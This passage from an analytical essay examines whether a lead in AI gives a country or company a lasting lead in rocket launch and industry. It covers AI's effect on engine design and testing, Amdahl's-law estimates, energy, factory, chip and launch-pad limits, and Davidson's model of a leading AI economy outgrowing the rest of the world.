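Ariane then lost its place to the Falcon 9. European governments approved the single-use Ariane 6 in December 2014, a year before SpaceX's first landing. Ariane 5 retired in July 2023, a year before Ariane 6 was ready, and in 2024 the European Union launched some of its Galileo navigation satellites on Falcon 9s.

These leads lasted about ten to twenty years. Ariane's history is the least worrying for SpaceX, because SpaceX is replacing its best rocket before anyone has matched it. The American and Soviet histories are more worrying. SpaceX depends on a single rocket until Starship can take over, as the United States once did. Starlink also pays for about three quarters of SpaceX's launches, much as a single budget paid for most Soviet ones.

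## Which parts of rocket and spacecraft development AI speeds up

An AI leader that owns no rockets has to develop one or help a rocket company do so. Either way, engineers have to design the rocket, simulate it, write its software, make the tools and parts, and test the engines. Then they need a license, test flights, and a way to repair the rocket and fly it again. AI already speeds up the work done on computers, in some cases enormously. There is much less evidence that it speeds up the physical work, such as making parts and testing engines, and a lot of that evidence comes from companies describing their own products.

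### Design and simulation

Frontier models are improving quickly at mechanical design. *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a test in which models rebuild parts from engineering drawings and wire circuit boards. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools, compared with 0.444 for the previous version. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* reports that the company's models already help its hardware teams test ideas faster. But the test doesn't measure whether a model can decide which part a rocket needs, which is harder than rebuilding a part from a drawing.

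The best-documented rocket engines designed by software come from LEAP 71, a company in Dubai. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the company went from specifications to firing two methane engines in under three weeks. Each was designed for about 20 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to hold up two tons. One had a standard bell-shaped nozzle and ran steadily, with a combustion efficiency above 93% of the theoretical maximum. Mature engines usually manage more than 95%. The other was an aerospike, whose exhaust flows along a central spike instead of inside a bell. It had trouble starting and made only one burn. All these figures are LEAP 71's own.

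LEAP 71 says its software, Noyron, designed the engines without direct human input, but people did much of the surrounding work. The University of Sheffield credits its team's guidance for an earlier engine working the first time. Fraunhofer, a German research organization, says in a product sheet that separate partners printed, heat-treated and prepared another small engine. Engines that lift large rockets also often have at least fifty times the thrust of the 20-kilonewton engines. Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use a 200-kilonewton LEAP 71 engine in its spacecraft, announced in March that a Chinese firm had printed one and that test firing would follow later in the year.

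Unlike the models that Anthropic or OpenAI sell, Noyron combines physics, engineering rules and manufacturing limits that its developers wrote into it, so it is closer to an elaborate design program than to a chatbot. LEAP 71's results show that software can design a working engine quickly, but not that having the best frontier AI helps.

AI can also speed up simulation. A model trained on many detailed simulations of airflow or heat can estimate the result for a new design in seconds instead of hours, but it becomes unreliable when the design differs much from those in its training data. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a survey of the field, cites studies in which guidance systems trained with machine learning performed competitively in simulated landings.

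AGI could plausibly do nearly all the design and simulation for a rocket and compare thousands of designs where a human team compares a handful. Engineers would still need physical tests to find out where the simulation is wrong.

### Software and operations

Blue Origin has said more about its use of AI than most launch companies. Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025* reports that the company runs more than 2,700 AI agents in engineering, manufacturing, software and supply. AWS, the Amazon cloud business that supplies the technology, says AI cut Blue Origin's software development time by 40% and the work of documenting software by 40 to 60%. It also says AI accelerated "lunar hardware development by 75%". *Think in Context*, a set of notes on an AWS keynote, ties this figure to a single product, a thermal battery for use on the Moon. The figure could mean that the work took a quarter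 of the usual time or that it went at 1.75 times the usual pace.

These statements come from a supplier and its customer, and neither says how it measured the savings. The agents have not been enough to get Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket flying regularly. SpaceX has disclosed less. *SpaceX speeds AI push with strategic hires* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company is hiring AI specialists for its engineering work, but gives no results.

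Spacecraft operations provide better evidence. In December 2025, Claude planned two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, of 210 and 246 meters, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude studied images taken from orbit and placed the waypoints that human planners normally choose. Engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, they made only minor changes, for instance near some sand ripples that were clearer in ground-level pictures Claude hadn't seen. The engineers estimate that the method will halve their planning time, but they haven't yet measured this. Faster planning won't shorten the drives, and the 246-meter one took two and a half hours.

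Machine learning from Stanford helped robots on the International Space Station plan their movements 50 to 60% faster, according to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026).

AGI could write and check nearly all of a rocket's software, and a handful of people might then run a busy launch program. Blue Origin says it wants one person to be able to run several launches. Engineers would still have to test the software on real computers connected to real valves, and those tests happen in real time, so rehearsing a ten-minute ascent takes ten minutes.

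### Tools and parts

Before a factory can make a rocket, it needs molds, fixtures and machines, and AI can design some of these quickly. NCC, a British center for manufacturing research, reports that the winner of a prize it helped run designed a six-axis industrial robot in under a minute, a task that usually takes engineers two weeks. The robot made test components that needed no rework. NCC doesn't say how long it took to build the robot.

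*Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part* (Keil, 2026) explains why a finished design is still far from a finished machine. For a custom part, a machinist has to choose the metal stock, the clamps, the cutting tools and the order of the cuts. Then the parts have to fit together. If ten parts in a row may each be off by 0.1 millimeters, the assembly may be off by as much as a millimeter even though every part matches its drawing. Outside suppliers add further delays. Keil recalls that SpaceX once delayed an engine firing on a Pacific island because the nearest shop with the right capacitor was about 6,000 miles away.

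MIT tested much of this with students in the spring of 2026. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes a contest in which seven teams had a few weeks to develop a small jet engine, with almost unlimited use of frontier models. One team used AI heavily to compare designs. None of its members had worked on gas turbines before, but it was the only one of the three finalists whose small test combustor lit on the first attempt. Suppliers then delayed the team week after week, and its full engine seized during the test when the rotor rubbed against the housing. The winning team had studied turbines and mostly avoided AI, though one of the professors thought that avoiding it had slowed them down.

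Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that manufacturing was still the limiting step. A contest between seven teams can't separate the effect of AI from that of experience, and models have improved since. But a better model would not have solved the supplier problem. AI searches found suppliers who had no interest in meeting the students' deadline, and the team already knew the suppliers who delivered.

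Factories also use some AI in production. GKN Aerospace, which makes engine parts, uses trained models at its Swedish plant to spot defects while a metal part is printing, according to 3D Printing Industry. The publication gives no figure for the time saved. With AGI and capable robots, a factory could run around the clock without waiting for scarce welders and machinists, though metal would still take time to print, cool and harden.

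Automation may also come late in a rocket's development. SpaceX's prospectus describes a five-step engineering method in which engineers question the requirements, delete parts, improve what is left, speed it up, and only then automate. Waiting makes sense when a machine can make only one thing, because each design change would mean rebuilding the machine. General-purpose robots that can take new instructions would weaken that reason for waiting.

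### Engine tests, licenses and flights

Engineers test an engine in steps, starting with short firings. Xinhua's *Chinese commercial space firm completes long-duration test of reusable rocket engine* (2026) reports that the startup Deep Blue Aerospace fired its new engine briefly several times before running it for 100 seconds. The engine produced 1,297.5 kilonewtons of thrust, about 65 times the thrust of LEAP 71's methane engines. *Main engine of China's reusable rocket passes long-duration firing test* (Du, 2026) describes a later stage of testing, in which CAS Space ran an engine for 620 seconds in total, 3.5 times as long as it would burn in flight, to show that it would last.

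The firing took barely ten minutes. Most of the time in an engine program goes into building the engine, mounting it on the stand, inspecting it afterwards and making new parts. LEAP 71 has fired about one engine a month over 18 months, although its software can produce designs much faster. AI can analyze the sensor data and suggest the next change within minutes, and robots could shorten the work between firings. Neither can shorten an endurance test, because the engine has to run for the full duration being tested.

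The speed of licensing depends more on institutions than on physics. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has up to 180 days to decide on a complete application, and environmental reviews can take longer. SpaceX said in August 2024 that Starship was ready for its fifth flight, and the FAA approved the flight in October. AI can draft applications and calculate the risk to people on the ground, and the FAA could use AI to check that work. Public consultation and political decisions would still take time, unless a government chose to shorten or skip them.

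Flight tests take longer to repeat than engine tests. Starship's first 14 flights, from April 2023 to September 2026, came a little over three months apart on average. LandSpace's Zhuque-3 lost its booster in December 2025, and Xinhua reports that about eight months later, in August 2026, the rocket achieved China's first recovery of a booster on land. A flight lasts minutes or hours, so nearly all of the time between flights goes into finding out what went wrong, changing the design and building the next rocket. AI could help with all three steps, and most with the diagnosis.

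How quickly a vehicle can be repaired and flown again will depend on how much damage each flight does. AI could compare thousands of inspection photographs within minutes, and robots might one day replace heat-shield tiles overnight. But replacing parts after every flight requires a supply of them, and engineers can learn how many times a part can safely fly only by flying it repeatedly.

### How much a partial speed-up is worth

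Suppose that AI speeds up some steps and leaves the others as they are. The effect on the whole program is

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the program's time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. A program that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the unchanged steps and p/s for the faster ones. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967.

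If p is 0.5 and s is 10, the program takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. With p at 0.5, it can never run more than twice as fast, however large s becomes. This value of p is illustrative, since there is no good measurement of it for a rocket program.

| Share of time that AI accelerates (p) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | s without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
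| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The formula also implies a limit on how much a lead in AI helps. Suppose the AI leader works 100 times as fast on the accelerated half of the program and a rival only 10 times as fast. The leader's whole program would run only about 9% faster than the rival's. The advantage grows as p rises, and at 0.95 the leader's program would run about 2.4 times as fast as the rival's.

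Software development is a parallel case in which AI's effect has been measured. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. The number of saved changes to code rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, and by 180% once developers also had agents that work on their own. At later stages, the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study.

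Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, developers raise the ratio of AI to human work by only about 2.5%. The two are mostly complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

If we read the 180% as coding that is 2.8 times as fast, the formula gives a p of about 0.36. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The 2.8 figure is generous, because some of the extra saved changes may be smaller or worse. Rocket development is probably harder to speed up than software, since a programmer can run a test in seconds and copy the finished product for free.

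### Whether AI could speed up the physical work too

The weak point of this argument is the assumption that the physical half of the program takes a fixed amount of time. AI could shorten that half too, in three ways.

Better simulation could replace many engine tests. In the 1960s, engineers fired the F-1, the main engine of the Saturn V Moon rocket, at full scale around 2,000 times while trying to fix combustion instability, a violent oscillation that can destroy an engine. They could not calculate which injector design would burn smoothly, so they built and fired one after another. If AI could reliably predict how a design would burn, a program might need a few dozen firings, mostly to confirm the prediction.

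Robots could also replace scarce technicians, and once one robot had learned the job, the others would not need years of training. Today's robots are some way from this, and researchers still hold competitions to see whether a two-armed robot can assemble a gearbox. Robots able to do technicians' work could set off an industrial explosion, with effects far beyond launch.

A company with cheap labor and plenty of money could also build many test articles in parallel. Suppose a program needs 12 test flights, flown three months apart over three years. If simulation makes half of them unnecessary and the company flies the other six in pairs, it needs three rounds, or nine months. The physical half of the program then goes four times as fast. If AI also makes the other half ten times as fast, the whole program takes 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175 of the original time. That is 5.7 times as fast, so a ten-year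 program would take 21 months.

This is possible in principle, but engineers learn less from parallel tests than from the same number of tests in sequence. Two rockets built at the same time share mistakes, and lessons from one can't be used in building the other. Simulations can also miss whatever their makers left out. SpaceX expected the concrete under the launch pad to survive Starship's first flight, but the engines tore it up. AGI might well have caught that, but a new kind of rocket has many such surprises, and it is hard to know beforehand that a simulation has covered them all.

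One sign that the physical work is speeding up would be new engines qualifying for flight after far fewer firings than their predecessors, without failing more often in flight. Another would be companies that use AI heavily shortening the time between test flights more than companies that don't. The clearest sign would be a new company developing its own large engine and reaching orbit in two or three years.

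A company that wants a rocket quickly still gains more from buying a proven engine than from having AI design a new one. So far, the fast projects have mostly relied on existing engines. LandSpace announced Zhuque-3 in late 2023 and reached orbit two years later, using an improved version of an engine it had already flown. Foust (2026) reports in *Rolling their own* that AST SpaceMobile, a satellite company worried about a shortage of launches, has decided to build its own rocket. The company says the rocket could fly as soon as 2028 because it will use engines from the rocket maker Firefly Aerospace.

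### Months of AI lead and years of rocket work

Chinese developers of open-weight models trail the best American models by some months. Most large rockets have taken seven to ten years from public announcement or approval to their first orbital flight.

| Rocket | Announced or approved | First orbital flight | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | September 2005 | June 2010 | 5 |
| Falcon Heavy | April 2011 | February 2018 | 7 |
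| Ariane 6 | December 2014 | July 2024 | 9.5 |
| Vulcan | April 2015 | January 2024 | 9 |
| New Glenn | September 2016 | January 2025 | 8 |
| Starship | September 2016 | September 2026 | 10 |

These figures understate the time needed, because work on the engines often began earlier and regular flights came later. Falcon Heavy was relatively quick partly because it is built from Falcon 9 boosters.

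Imagine two companies that start the same rocket on the same day with the same money and skill. It would take either of them T years without AI. One has AI that makes the whole program S times as fast, and the other gets equally good AI L years later. The first finishes after T/S years and the second after L + (T − L)/S. The difference is

launch lead = L × (1 − 1/S)

The launch lead is therefore always shorter than the AI lead that produced it. If L is six months and S is 1.8, the launch lead is less than three months. Even if S were 10, it would be a little over five months.

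It is harder still for an AI leader that starts behind. If the rival is D years of ordinary work ahead and has plenty of work left, the AI leader finishes first only if

L × (S − 1) > D

At an S of 1.8, a six-month AI lead makes up for about five months of rocket work. Closing China's roughly ten-year gap in booster reuse with a six-month AI lead would require an S above 21, which is possible only if AI speeds up work that takes more than 95% of the program's time. With the more optimistic S of 5.7 from the parallel test flights, the AI lead would have to last a little over two years to close the gap.

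All of this assumes that the AI leader keeps its best models from the launch leader. If the launch leader can rent equally good AI from the start, L is zero and the AI leader does not narrow the gap between them.

The United States leads China in both AI and launch, and its AI lead extends its launch lead by only a few months. AI that reaches both countries has a larger effect, which is to shorten the launch lead. If both countries work 1.8 times as fast, ten years of rocket work take about five and a half, so China would trail by fewer years, although more would happen in each year.

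## Energy, factories and chips as limits on space industry

If the United States and China had equally good AI, neither would gain on the other in space by using it. Any advantage would have to come from things AI can't supply by itself, such as electricity, factories, chips and launch pads. This suggests that China should eventually lead in launch, because it generates the most electricity and has the most factories. It doesn't lead yet, mainly because electricity and ordinary factory capacity aren't what limit launch.

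### Why the scarcest input earns the most

Suppose every satellite needs design work, time in a factory and a place on a rocket, and that extra design work can't make up for a missing factory or rocket. Then

satellites launched per year = the smallest of D, F and L

D is the number of satellites that engineers can design and prepare for production in a year, F is the number that factories can build, and L is the number that rockets can launch. If D is 120, F is 100 and L is 300, then rockets launch 100 satellites that year. If AI raises D to 12,000, they still launch only 100. With D at that level, adding factory capacity increases the number launched until F reaches 300, when launch capacity becomes the limit.

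The owner of the limiting input also gets the money left after other suppliers are paid. Suppose factory capacity is the limit, and a satellite in orbit is worth $10 million, costs $3 million to design and costs $2 million to launch. Designers and rocket companies have spare capacity, so they compete for work and can't charge much more than their costs. The factory owner gets the remaining $5 million. If AI then makes design almost free, and several AI companies compete to provide it, the factory owner gets almost $8 million, even if it has no AI of its own.

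Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this reasoning to countries. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American companies with AGI would do much of their business abroad, for example by instructing workers in German factories. If those companies competed with each other, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. An AI company without rivals could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains itself. Forethought's argument is a tentative guess, but it gives a reason why an AI leader might not get rich from what its AI makes possible.

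Rao's model of the launch market gives a similar result, with SpaceX's launches as the scarce input.

In practice, inputs can partly substitute for one another. With abundant AI, engineers could put more design effort into making satellites lighter or quicker to build, so the same factories and rockets would produce and launch somewhat more of them. Scarcity also lasts only until someone builds more of the scarce input, so an input gives its owner a lasting advantage only if it is both scarce and slow to expand. A solar-panel factory takes a year or two to build and a leading chip plant perhaps three to five, while reusable rockets have taken about a decade to develop.

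### The energy needed to reach orbit

Energy is unlikely to limit launch. Giving a kilogram the speed and height of a low orbit takes about 33 megajoules, or about nine kilowatt-hours, which is less than the roughly 14 kilowatt-hours needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminum. Nine kilowatt-hours of electricity would cost less than a dollar at American industrial prices. Launching a kilogram on a Falcon 9 costs SpaceX about $2,100, so the minimum energy accounts for well under 0.1% of the cost.

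Rockets use far more energy than the minimum because they spend most of it accelerating propellant and exhaust. The current Starship holds about 5,200 metric tons of propellant. It burns about 3.6 kilograms of oxygen with each kilogram of methane, so a full load is about 1,130 tons of methane and 4,070 tons of oxygen. With a 100-ton payload, burning that much methane releases about 565 megajoules per kilogram of payload, about 17 times the minimum.

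A full load of Starship propellant costs about $1.9 million, or $19 per kilogram of payload, even at high prices of a dollar per kilogram for methane and 20 cents for oxygen. Propellant would become a large part of the cost only if Starship became extremely cheap to fly. At a launch cost of $100 per kilogram, for example, it would make up about a fifth.

The table shows what Starship would need to lift a hundred times the world's 2025 payload, and to make the 10,000 flights a year that Musk expects by 2030. The world produces a little over four trillion cubic meters of natural gas a year, or about 2.9 billion tons.

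| | A hundred times the 2025 payload | Musk's 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per year | 2,700 | 10,000 |
| Payload (metric tons) | 270,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Methane (million tons) | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| Share of world gas output | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Liquid oxygen (million tons) | 11 | 41 |
| Electricity to make the oxygen (terawatt-hours) | about 7 | about 24 |

World gas supply would begin to limit Starship launches only at hundreds of thousands of flights a year. Oil producers flare about nine times as much gas each year as 10,000 flights would use. According to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), by Ember, a research group that tracks the world's power supply, 81 million tons of liquefied gas were shipped through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, about seven times what those 10,000 flights would use.

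Getting the propellant to the pad is harder. A road tanker carries around 20 tons, so filling one Starship takes about 260 truckloads, and 27 flights a day would take about 7,000. A busy launch site would need a gas pipeline and its own plants to liquefy methane and separate oxygen from air. These are ordinary industrial plants, though they need land, permits and a good power connection.

AI needs more energy than rockets do. Power stations could turn the methane for 10,000 flights into about 77 terawatt-hours of electricity, using Ember's conversion. Data centers used 788 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Energy Institute figures reported in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026), though Ember cites a figure of around 500. On either figure, an AI company has much more reason than a rocket company to worry about its electricity supply.

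### Power plants, factories and robots

China leads the United States in most general measures of industry, often by a wide margin.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand, 2025 (terawatt-hours) | 4,536 | 10,573 | 16,670 |
| Growth in electricity demand, 2025 (terawatt-hours) | 131 | 503 | 215 |
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 (trillions of dollars) | 2.9 | 4.7 | about 9 |
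| Solar panels made, 2025 (share of world) | 3% | 80% | 17% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 38,500 | 354,000 | about 208,000 |

According to Ember, China's electricity demand grew by nearly four times as much as America's in 2025. IntelliNews' *China added a Germany-sized electricity grid last year* (2026) uses Ember's data to compare the increase in China's generation to Germany's total generation.

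The gap in new power plants is wider still. China's generating capacity grew by about 540 gigawatts in 2025, based on the official totals in pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The United States added 53 gigawatts, including 15 of batteries, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). American developers planned to add 86 gigawatts in 2026, so the United States is speeding up too. Growth in electricity demand is the better comparison, because capacity measures output at full power and most of China's new plants are solar and wind farms, which seldom run at full power.

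Manufacturing value added is what factories earn from sales minus what they pay for materials and services. The figures in the table are World Bank data cited in The Strategist's *US can't overcome manufacturing gap with China* (2025). China's manufacturing output in 2023 was larger than that of the United States, Japan and Germany combined, according to CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*.

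China's lead in new robots is about nine to one, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed in China, so the country doesn't just buy foreign machines. But most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed task. The number installed measures how quickly factories are automating, and is weak evidence about who will have the general-purpose robots that an industrial explosion would need.

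### Why China's solar lead earns so little

Controlling an important input is not enough to capture the gains, as the losses of Chinese solar companies show. Five of the largest expected to lose a combined $4.6 billion to $5.2 billion in 2025, according to company forecasts collected in *Trends of PV industry* (Kaizuka and Okazaki, 2026). Factories around the world can make over 1,400 gigawatts of panels a year, but they made only about 810 in 2025. With so much idle capacity, competition pushed prices below cost, and customers got the benefit.

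Governments can still make an abundant input scarce for a particular buyer. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 12 technologies for making solar equipment, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026). Reuters' *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026) reported that one reason was the growing use of solar technology in aerospace and defense.

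These controls could affect SpaceX directly. Electrek reports that Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Musk, each plan to make 100 gigawatts of solar equipment a year in the United States. To start, Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of machinery from Chinese suppliers such as Suzhou Maxwell, according to Fortune. Suzhou Maxwell needs Beijing's permission to export the machinery.

Satellites need solar cells, and the United States makes very few. Kaizuka and Okazaki put US capacity at 3.2 gigawatts of cells a year. If future satellites carried 50 watts of solar cells per kilogram, 270,000 tons of satellites would need about 13.5 gigawatts. That is about four times US annual capacity but less than 2% of the panels the world made in 2025.

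Solar cells in orbit also need p-type silicon, which withstands radiation better, but manufacturers have almost entirely moved to the more efficient n-type. P-type cells dominated the market as recently as 2023, so Chinese companies could probably make them in bulk again fairly quickly, but American companies would first have to build most of the factories.

### Chips

China is weakest in advanced chips. A 2024 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips (those below 10 nanometers) and South Korea had 31%. The United States and China had essentially none. Both have some now, because the Taiwanese company TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona and China's SMIC makes somewhat older types of these chips. The study's forecast for 2032 was 28%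 for the United States and 2% for China.

The United States doesn't control the chip industry alone either. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and those machines depend on German mirrors. Forethought argues that any country trying to make chips entirely by itself would produce far fewer at first, because it would have to rediscover what companies such as ASML already know. But nearly all the countries that carry out essential steps in chipmaking are American allies or, in Taiwan's case, depend on American support.

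Chips are a smaller constraint on launch than on AI. A rocket can fly with older processors, and an internet satellite mostly needs radio chips, many of which don't use the smallest circuits. Advanced chips would limit space industry if satellites carried large numbers of AI processors, as SpaceX plans. The supply of advanced chips also limits how much design work AI can do, so D in the satellite example could never be infinite. A country with the best AI model but few chips could run fewer copies than a rival with a slightly worse model and many more chips.

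### Engines, metals and launch pads

The number of engines a larger launch industry needs depends mostly on how often each stage is reused. Each Starship has 39 engines, 33 on the booster and six on the upper stage, called Ship. If SpaceX flew 2,700 times a year and each stage lasted 50 flights, it would have to build 54 boosters and 54 Ships a year. They would need about 2,100 engines, or six a day. If each Ship flew only once and boosters still lasted 50 flights, SpaceX would need about 18,000 engines a year, or nearly 50 a day. In 2022 a NASA official said that SpaceX was making about one a day.

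Steel would not be a problem in either case, since building 2,700 Ships a year would take roughly 400,000 tons of stainless, less than 1% of world output. The engines need special nickel alloys that survive hot, high-pressure oxygen, and SpaceX developed its own. China has more control over the supply of some minor metals. It produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, which is used in satellite radio chips and high-efficiency solar cells. It has required licenses for gallium exports since 2023.

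Launch pads are a more serious limit, at least under current approvals. By early 2026 American agencies had finished environmental reviews that allowed up to 145 Starship launches a year, 25 from Texas and 120 from two sites in Florida. At 100 tons each, those flights could lift 14,500 tons, more than five times the world's payload in 2025. Lifting a hundred times the 2025 payload would take almost 19 times as many launches. Eight pads would be enough if each could launch once a day, but people living nearby would have to put up with the noise, and airlines would have to fly around closed airspace several times a day.

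The payloads would also have to be manufactured. The world's car factories produce 270,000 tons of cars in less than a day, but building that weight of satellites would be a large undertaking by the standards of the airliner industry. Boeing and Airbus delivered about 1,400 aircraft in 2025, which together weighed very roughly 75,000 tons empty. Starlink satellites are more like cars than most spacecraft are, because they come off a production line in large numbers, but building a hundred times as much would still mean creating an industry larger than airliner manufacturing.

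### What limits launch, and who holds it

Profits are a rough guide to what is scarce. Customers pay SpaceX about twice what a Falcon 9 launch costs the company. TSMC kept about 60% of its 2025 revenue after production costs, while solar manufacturers sold at a loss. Profits can also come from brand loyalty or government protection, but by this measure launch and advanced chips are scarce today, and general manufacturing is not.

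| Input | Does it limit launch now? | Would it limit a hundredfold expansion? | Who holds most of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable rockets and experience flying them | Yes | Yes, unless Ship can fly many times | SpaceX |
| Launch pads and permits | Not much | Yes | The American and Chinese governments |
| Satellite factories | Not much | Yes | SpaceX today, but China has the most factories it could convert |
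| Solar cells | No | Yes, for the United States | China |
| Advanced chips | No | Only if many satellites carry AI chips | Taiwan and South Korea, with Dutch machines |
| Methane, oxygen and electricity | No | Only locally | Many countries |

Energy hardly matters for launch, even at a hundred times today's scale, but manufacturing helps decide who leads in space. It matters more as the industry grows, and would matter most if several countries had good reusable rockets.

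### Whether China's factories could win

China's case rests on the range of its industries as well as the size of its output. It is the only country with every industrial category in the United Nations classification, according to *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world* (Lyu and Chen, 2026), a commentary from the state news agency. A rocket builder there can get most parts from domestic suppliers, often within a short drive. Some of these suppliers already work to aerospace standards, since about 200 Chinese companies support Airbus's commercial aircraft production.

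China also builds quickly. It broke ground on its commercial launch site on Hainan in July 2022 and held the first launch there in November 2024. The government can approve more pads without years of lawsuits, although crowded coasts and falling rocket stages cause problems in China too.

The best argument on the other side is that general factory output evidently does not produce reusable rockets by itself. Lyu and Chen say that 2025 was China's 16th year in a row as the world's largest manufacturer, so its run began in 2010, the year the Falcon 9 first flew. SpaceX built its entire lead in reusable rockets while China manufactured more than the United States, and China didn't recover a booster until July 2026.

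The quality of manufacturing matters as well as the quantity. *China becomes the world's fourth manufacturing power* (Li, 2025) reports an index from the Chinese Academy of Engineering that gives the United States 191 points for 2024 and puts Germany, China and Japan between 120 and 140. The scores depend heavily on how the academy weights each component, but a Chinese institution has no obvious reason to favor the United States.

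However, factories can switch to aerospace quickly once they have a proven design. In 1941, Ford broke ground on its Willow Run plant in Michigan to build a bomber that another company had designed. The plant struggled at first, but by 1944 it was finishing about one bomber an hour. Chinese car and electronics companies could plausibly do the same for satellites and rocket stages, but they lack a fully reusable rocket to build.

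China might not need a fully reusable rocket. A partly reusable rocket like the Falcon 9 can lift about 17.5 tons and throws away only its upper stage, so lifting 270,000 tons would use up about 15,400 upper stages a year, or 42 a day. Musk has put the cost of a Falcon 9 upper stage at roughly $10 million. At that price the stages would cost $154 billion a year, about 3% of China's manufacturing value added, and mass production would probably make them much cheaper. China could therefore reach a hundredfold expansion by mass-producing upper stages, if it were willing to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on stages that SpaceX hopes to replace with 54 reusable Ships.

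## Whether an AI lead grows into a lead in industry as a whole

China has the most factories today, but a country with AGI could build new ones. If its economy grew fast enough, it could end up with more factories, including rocket plants, than the rest of the world combined. In August 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively concluded that the leading AI country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

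Such a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world if it chose to. It could do so without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, which is why Davidson finds the economic route worth studying.

### Why a larger economy might pull away

National economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it would stay that way if both grew at the same rate.

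Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern because a country could then turn output into labor. Today, a country that gets richer can build more machines but not more workers. In an industrial explosion, it could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, so its growth rate would rise as its economy got larger.

He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

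Y₀ is an economy's starting output and t is time. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the world consists of two blocs that neither trade nor share technology. One starts with an output of 60 and the other with 40, and k is 1/6000. At t = 90, the larger bloc's output is 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600, and the smaller bloc's is 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100.

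| Time | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | about 118 | 98% |

The time units are arbitrary. The larger bloc's output takes 50 units to double, then 25, then 12.5. The equation makes that output infinite at t = 100, so the equation must fail before then, when growth reaches a physical limit. The argument requires only that very fast growth lasts long enough before that point.

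The smaller bloc follows the same path, 50 time units later. Davidson makes the same point with realistic numbers. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, it is about 14 years ahead. Suppose both speed up until output doubles every two years. The leader is still 14 years ahead, but output now doubles seven times in 14 years, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large and makes up more than 99% of the two economies' combined output.

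Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. He thinks factories and AI could eventually double in weeks, but no economy has come close to that. There is also little sign today that size makes a country grow faster. Small countries such as Singapore have grown very quickly by importing machines and ideas. The equation describes a bloc that closes itself off, and most objections to the argument are about whether a country could or would do that.

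### Trade, foreign suppliers and later splits

When countries trade with each other, their growth is more like that of a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would form a larger bloc and outgrow the United States. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

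A country with a strong lead in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces about one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. An eightfold rise in that ratio would make it eight to three, or a little over 70% of world output. If China led in AI, the same rise would give it two thirds of world output. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a tiny share.

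An alliance might already be large enough. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. That adds up to 50.5%, which is a very thin majority. In the hyperbolic model, a leader that starts at a against a rival's b must grow by a factor of

98b / (a − b)

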